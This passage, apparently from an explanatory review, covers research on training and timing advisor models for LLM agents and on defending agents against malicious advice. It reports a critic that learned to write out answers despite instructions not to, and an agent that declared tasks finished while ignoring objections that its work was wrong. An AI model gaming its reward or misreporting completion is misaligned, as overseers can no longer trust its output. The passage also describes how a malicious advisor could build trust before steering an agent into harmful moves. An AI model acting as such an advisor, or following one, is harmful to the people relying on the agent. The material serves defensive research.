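where the 16 rewards average $\mu_R$ and have a standard deviation of $\sigma_R$. If four of the 16 continuations succeed, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the successful pieces of advice get +1.73 and the others get −0.58. If all 16 end the same way, the advice made no visible difference and the program discards the group. Since each piece gets only one continuation, the critic sometimes earns a reward for bad advice because the agent was lucky. This seems to average out, because five continuations per piece gave similar final results.

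The agent and the critic were both Qwen3 models with 4 billion parameters. Alone, the agent won 23.8% of ALFWorld's 134 test games, averaged over eight attempts at each. It won 20.2% with an untrained critic and 49.7% with the trained one. The small loss with the untrained critic could be chance, but the gain from training is much too large to be. The agent had the same prompt with both critics, so the prompt doesn't explain the gain. Training covered only three of the six types of chore in the test.

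The agent could ask for advice only three times per game, which limits repetitive advice, and asking did not use up a step.

One risk is that the critic learns to do the task itself. In an experiment with maths problems, after a few hundred training steps it began to write out solutions for the agent to copy. The reward encourages this, because no advice can score higher than advice that contains the right answer. In two published examples from web research, the trained critic also gave the agent the answer to submit, despite instructions not to complete the task. This is fine if the answer is right, but the critic is then a second solver, and the agent gains little if the critic can't solve the task either.

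Training Caddie takes a lot of computation. Each sampled situation needs 16 continuations, and the critics took between 800 and 2,000 training steps on eight high-end graphics processors. The program must also be able to return to the same situation 16 times, which is easy in a text game but often impossible on a live website. Training the agent directly may be simpler if the developers are able to do so. On questions that require combining several passages of text, direct training raised the agent's success rate from 21.6% to 49.7%, slightly more than the 46.9% the original agent reached with a trained critic. Adding a new critic to the trained agent raised its success rate further, to 63.6%.

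### When a strong advisor makes things worse

Another option is to ask a very capable model for advice instead of training a critic. Polezhaev and colleagues tried this with Kimi K3, a large open model from Moonshot AI. The table compares its advice with that of their small trained critics. The critic in the ALFWorld row was trained on that game, and the critics in the other rows were trained on multi-passage questions.

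| Success rate, % | Agent alone | With Kimi K3 as critic | With trained 4B critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, Qwen3 4B | 23.8 | 30.2 | 49.7 |
| Multi-passage questions, Qwen3.8 27B | 46.6 | 41.1 | 55.9 |
| Multi-passage questions, Kimi K3 | 38.6 | 30.2 | 51.0 |
| Web research, Qwen3.8 27B | 48.8 | 41.8 | 49.8 |
| Airline customer service, Qwen3.8 27B | 74.4 | 62.5 | 78.1 |
| Shop customer service, Qwen3.8 27B | 50.3 | 59.7 | 58.1 |

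Kimi K3's advice lowered success in four of the six cases, including the one where it advised a copy of itself. The airline test has only 20 tasks and some of the other differences are small, so the individual figures are uncertain. But a model that is good at a task is clearly not always good at advising on it. The small critic, a much weaker model, raised Kimi K3's success rate by 12 points.

A critic trained to judge an agent's work well can still give harmful advice. Agent-RRM, a critic trained on evaluations written by a teacher model, lowered the success rate in the airline test from 74.4% to 49.4%. It had learned to write good assessments of an agent's work, which is a different skill from improving the agent's next step.

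Reasonable advice can do harm. In one web research example, the agent had already found the title of the paper it was looking for. An untrained critic then advised it to check whether a co-author of a textbook had really been at Stanford, and the agent spent the rest of its budget on that detail and never submitted the title. In a run with the same evidence, the trained critic advised the agent to answer. The check was a detour, like those that probably used up GPT-3.5's steps in WebShop.

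The best advice also depends on the agent. In web research, the 4-billion-parameter agent tended to stop before it had enough evidence and did best after advice on what to search for next, while the 27-billion-parameter agent tended to search for too long and did best after advice to answer. These are only correlations, because the agents chose when to ask. If the advice did cause the better results, an advisor that always recommends another search would help the smaller agent and delay the larger one.

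In *How to Train Your Advisor* (2026), Asawa, Zhu and colleagues trained a small advisor with a similar reward and called the approach Advisor Models. According to Polezhaev and colleagues, this advisor also writes advice for a model whose weights stay fixed and learns from that model's success. The main difference is timing. Advisor Models give advice before an attempt, after a finished one or, in coding tasks, every five steps. Caddie compares several pieces of advice from the same point in the middle of a task, which makes it easier to tell whether the advice or an earlier step led to success. Both groups found that an advisor trained with a weaker agent can help stronger ones.

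### Advice based on the agent's own failures

*Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation* (Koyluoglu, 2026) trains an advisor without reinforcement learning. The agent first attempts every training task under several strategies. Koyluoglu then uses fixed rules and a language model that can see the right answers to identify which advice would have helped, and a small advisor learns by imitation to produce that advice from the task description alone. In two of the four tests, including the WebShop test, ties between a strategy and the agent's normal behaviour go to the normal behaviour, so the advisor also learns when to recommend no change of strategy. The agent receives the advice only once, before it starts, so the advice isn't repeated at every step, but the advisor can't react to anything the agent discovers.

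One test ran a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 agent on WebShop's standard 500 test instructions. Advice raised the agent's success rate from 3.8% to 23.2%. This is a large gain, but the specialist model that Yao and colleagues trained in 2022 reached 29.1% without advice.

The wording of the advice mattered a great deal. Missed options, such as a shirt's size or colour, accounted for 69% of the reward the agent lost in training. General advice to inspect all the option buttons and click the required ones did not help, but an exact instruction, such as to click the size button labelled "x-large" before buying, raised the average score by almost 9 points out of 100. Some advice that sounded sensible did harm. Advice on how to search lowered the score by 5.5 points, and advice to verify the product type and price by 1.9, because the agent rejected suitable products and started new searches.

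About four fifths of the total improvement did not require a trained advisor. The exact instructions only repeat what the customer asked for, and a simple text-matching rule can extract them. With these instructions alone, the agent solved 19.4% of the tasks.

A much stronger agent benefited from general advice. This commercial research agent, from Samaya AI, where Koyluoglu works, answered questions about company finances. Advice raised the share of grading criteria it met from 52.9% to 56.6%. In a test on separate questions, the gain disappeared when the advice left out general directives, such as to cover every company named in the question. Koyluoglu suggests that a small agent struggles to decide when general guidance applies, and that an exact instruction removes the need to decide. This is plausible, but the tasks differed as well as the agents, and no experiment gave both kinds of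 advice to a small and a large agent on the same task.

Advice can raise an agent's average accuracy while making many of its answers worse. In a test with database queries, the small agent's accuracy rose from 40.0% to 43.1% on 1,074 questions, a net gain of 33 correct answers. But 72 right answers became wrong, so about 105 wrong answers must have become right. Some of these answers would have changed without advice, because the agent's answers vary from run to run. When advice did harm, the agent had usually applied a general instruction where it didn't fit, such as by joining a table that the query didn't need. Accuracy rose by 5.2 points on simple questions but fell by 4.2 points on the most challenging ones, possibly because the advisor couldn't see the database's structure and had to guess what the agent most needed to know on a hard question.

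Most of the cost of building the advisor comes from running the agent under every strategy. For the finance agent, running four strategies on 1,819 training questions at about a dollar per run costs around $7,000. Training the advisor then takes a few hours on one graphics processor. The advice raised the cost per question from $0.93 to $1.14, partly because the agent did extra work to follow it. For comparison, the agent's own high-effort setting scored 56.0% and cost $1.81 per question.

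### Choosing when to ask

Even good advice can come at the wrong time. Polezhaev and colleagues gave their agent one critique at a fixed step, and moving the critique from step 3 to step 4 raised the agent's success on multi-passage questions from 17.8% to 30.9%. They could explain some of these timing effects, such as when advice arrived after the agent had committed to a wrong approach, but not all of them.

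*Ask Your Advisor* (Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues, 2026) introduces ARIA, a small controller that learns when to consult an advisor. The agent is Gemini 3 Flash, and the advisor is the stronger and more expensive Gemini 3.1 Pro. ARIA can consult the advisor before each new instruction to the agent, when progress stalls, and just before the agent delivers its result. It can do so at most four times per task.

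ARIA ignores how confident the agent sounds. It looks at how far the task has progressed (four stages), whether the latest output was clean, contained an error or did not exist, and whether the agent has already received advice. That makes 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 possible states. For each state, ARIA keeps two averages from training, one for consulting and one for staying silent. They are averages of

$$G = Y - \kappa n,$$

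where $Y$ is 1 if the agent solved the task and 0 if not, $n$ is the number of consultations from that point on, and $\kappa$ is the price of one consultation. ARIA picks the option with the higher average. In software repair, $\kappa$ was about 0.03, so one consultation had to raise the chance of success by about 3 percentage points to be worthwhile.

The table compares ARIA with other ways of timing the advice. Each figure is an average over three runs, and the cost in brackets covers all the tasks in one run.

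| Success rate, % | Software repair | Command-line tasks | Telephone customer service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 18.0 ($11) | 21.3 ($10) | 72.5 ($5) |
| Advice at random times | 28.0 ($17) | 30.7 ($22) | 85.8 ($8) |
| Agent's own program decides | 29.3 ($16) | 30.0 ($18) | 87.5 ($6) |
| First four opportunities | 34.0 ($21) | 35.3 ($28) | 87.5 ($9) |
| Fixed rule: start, end and when stalled | 41.3 ($22) | 34.7 ($27) | 83.3 ($7) |
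| ARIA | 48.0 ($22) | 34.7 ($25) | 93.3 ($8) |
| Advisor does the task itself | 62.0 ($46) | 51.3 ($61) | 98.3 ($23) |

In software repair, ARIA solved 20 percentage points more tasks than advice at random times did, with slightly more consultations (2.8 per task compared with 2.5). A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance, but ARIA's lead over the simple fixed rule might be, and on command-line tasks ARIA did no better than that rule. A developer who doesn't want to train a controller could therefore get much of the benefit by having the agent ask for advice at the start, at the end and whenever progress stalls.

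When the program that coordinates the agent chose when to ask for advice, it asked in fewer than half of the software tasks, and mostly late. ARIA asked more often. In software repair, more than half of its consultations came just before delivery, when the advisor could still send the work back for one revision. The false finishes in ALFWorld, where GPT-3.5 stopped without completing the chore, are a similar problem. An agent that treats an unfinished task as finished has no reason to ask for help, so the decision to ask has to come from outside the agent.

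Timing matters less when advice is plentiful. When allowed up to ten consultations instead of four, agents that asked at every opportunity solved 54.7% of the software tasks, more than ARIA did, and cost about $28 per run. In customer service, though, the extra advice lowered success.

Training ARIA takes only about 150 practice attempts per type of task and requires no changes to either language model. The limit of four consultations also caps repetitive advice. But ARIA offers little protection against a malicious advisor. Its 24 states don't record whether recent advice was good, so it would keep consulting an advisor that turned hostile after training.

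### Advice that the agent ignores

When advice was better timed, the agent often failed because it ignored relevant advice, which is the opposite of GPT-3.5's problem. Sowietzki and colleagues had a language model identify the main cause of each failed run. In software repair, ignoring relevant advice was the main cause of 58% of failures with ARIA, compared with 16% when advice came at random times. That is about 44 runs compared with 16, so the share didn't rise only because other failures became rarer. The agent ignored advice most often just before delivery, which is when ARIA consulted most.

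Gemini 3.1 Pro identified the causes, but it was also the advisor, so it might have been biased towards blaming the agent. The researchers therefore checked 40 runs by hand and agreed with its verdict in 35, including only 7 of the 10 that involved ARIA. In every run in this sample where the advisor objected at the last consultation, the agent received the objection and declared the task finished without correcting anything.

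This shows that a low follow rate can be as much of a problem as a high one, although the agent might still have failed if it had listened, since the advice may have been incomplete or too difficult to carry out. GPT-3.5 wasted steps on useless suggestions, while Gemini 3 Flash ignored warnings that its work was wrong. A general instruction to be more sceptical of advice might have helped GPT-3.5 but would probably have made Gemini 3 Flash worse.

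### Rating advice before the agent acts on it

Training and timing assume that the advisor is trying to help. Robinson and colleagues designed a method for cases where it may not be. They use the finding that models rate harmful moves below helpful ones when asked, and they keep the advisor's arguments away from the parts of the decision that persuasion could affect. For each decision, the program makes three separate calls to the agent's model:

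1. The first call reads the advice and extracts the action it recommends.
2. The second call rates that action from −1 (harmful) to +1 (the best possible), without seeing the advisor's text. This rating is $v$.
3. The third call chooses the action the model would take without any advice.

The program then updates its trust in the advisor, $\lambda$, which lies between 0 and 1. It treats the rating as evidence of whether the advisor is benevolent or malicious:

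$$\ell_b = \frac{1+v}{2}, \qquad \ell_m = \frac{1-v}{2}, \qquad P = \frac{\ell_b \lambda}{\ell_b \lambda + \ell_m (1-\lambda)}.$$

$P$ is the trust that Bayes' rule would give. The program moves only part of the way towards it, and takes smaller steps when the rating is close to zero:

$$\lambda_{\text{new}} = \lambda + \alpha\,|v|\,(P - \lambda).$$

Finally, the program compares the new trust, $\lambda_{\text{new}}$, with $\tau$, an estimate of how often the agent succeeds alone. If the advisor's action differs from the agent's own choice, the program follows the advisor only when $\lambda_{\text{new}} > \tau$.

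Suppose trust starts at 0.5, $\alpha$ is 0.5 as in the experiment, and the agent solves 70% of tasks alone, so $\tau$ = 0.7. With $\lambda$ = 0.5, $P$ is simply $(1+v)/2$, so one piece of advice with a positive rating raises trust to

$$0.5 + 0.5\,v\left(\frac{1+v}{2} - 0.5\right) = 0.5 + 0.25\,v^2.$$

This exceeds 0.7 only if $v$ is above about 0.89, so the agent must rate the advisor's action almost perfect before it gives up its own choice. Even a perfect rating raises trust only to 0.75, so an agent that solves more than 75% of tasks alone would never follow the first piece of advice it disagrees with.

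A longer series of good advice would get past this limit, but only if trust carries over from one decision to the next. It must carry over within a web navigation task, which has several decisions. Robinson and colleagues do not state whether it also carries over between tasks, but their results suggest that it resets to 0.5. From there, one piece of bad advice can't lower trust below 0.25, so with $\tau$ set to 0.2, the program would always follow the advisor in a single-decision task. At that setting, the agents solved none of the purchase and code tasks with a malicious advisor and all of them with a helpful one. If trust had carried over, the average rating for harmful purchases would have brought it below 0.2 by about the seventh of the ten purchases, and the agents would have started making their own choices.

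### How much protection is too much?

For the main test, Robinson and colleagues set $\tau$ to each model's measured success rate on each type of task. The method raised success under malicious advice by 36.4 percentage points on average. A simple alternative was to warn the agent that the recommendation could be helpful or manipulative, and to tell it to follow the recommendation only if it believed the recommendation was correct. The warning raised success by 18.1 points. Both also made helpful advice less useful, with losses of 17.2 points for the rating method and 15.6 for the warning.

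With the rating method, the type of advice made little difference to the agents' average success across all tasks. They succeeded 66.9% of the time with malicious advice and 73.9% with helpful advice, compared with 71.2% without an advisor. Deleting all advice would have worked about as well with a third as many calls. The results for each type of task are more encouraging. Each cell gives the success rate with malicious advice, then with helpful advice.

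| Success rate, % | Web navigation | Online purchases | Code changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advisor | 79.2 | 67.8 | 66.7 |
| Advice without protection | 29.2 / 83.3 | 21.7 / 91.7 | 40.8 / 98.3 |
| Warning in the prompt | 54.2 / 62.5 | 50.0 / 71.7 | 41.7 / 92.5 |
| Rating method, $\tau$ = measured skill | 70.8 / 66.7 | 66.7 / 71.7 | 63.3 / 83.3 |
| Rating method, $\tau$ = 0.5 | 45.8 / 33.3 | 58.3 / 93.3 | 55.0 / 100.0 |

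With $\tau$ = 0.5, the program follows the advisor in a single-decision task whenever the rating is above zero. For purchases and code changes, this worked better than the setting the researchers recommend, unless the advisor was very likely to be malicious. Compared with having no advisor, the agents lost about 11 points when the advice was malicious and gained about 29 when it was helpful. On these tasks, an advisor would therefore be worth having if it were helpful more than about 27% of the time, compared with about 56% without any protection. This shows discernment, because the agents kept nearly all the benefit of good advice and avoided much of the harm of bad advice. The comparison covers only 20 tasks, and $\tau$ = 0.5 looks best partly because it was chosen after the results were known, so new tasks might give a less favourable result.

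Web navigation is the exception, because the lower setting did badly there with both kinds of advisor, even though the helpful one always knew the shortest route. Distrust alone can't explain this, since success with helpful advice fell further, to 20.8%, when $\tau$ was only 0.2. The program may have switched between the advisor's route and the agent's own, or it may have misread which link the advisor meant. The models also gave low ratings to nearly all moves on these sites, which left the program with little useful information. In Sokoban, where the ratings of harmful moves were less accurate than in the other tasks, the simple warning protected the agents better than the rating method did.

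For code changes, the warning recovered less than one percentage point of the performance lost to malicious advice, perhaps because the agents could answer only with a letter.

Because trust builds up over several decisions, an attacker could also give good advice first and harmful advice later. For the agent with $\tau$ = 0.7, four pieces of advice rated 0.5 raise trust to 0.72. If the advisor then recommends a move rated −0.2, trust falls only to 0.71, and the program makes the move even though the agent's own model rates it as slightly harmful. A move rated −0.5 would lower trust to about 0.66, and the program would reject it. Robinson and colleagues tested only advisors that were always helpful or always malicious, so their results don't show how well the method handles one that switches between the two. A simple safeguard would be to reject any move with a negative rating, however much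 the program trusts the advisor.

The same ratings could catch honest mistakes and random suggestions, as long as the model recognises them as useless. Repetitive advice is harder to catch, because "go to shelf 2" looks reasonable unless the rating prompt also shows that the agent has just been there. The method needs three calls per decision instead of one, and someone has to measure the agent's skill beforehand to set $\tau$. That is little extra work for a purchase or a change to a program, but an agent that takes hundreds of small steps might do better to rate only the advice that conflicts with its own choice, since the rating doesn't affect the action when the two agree.
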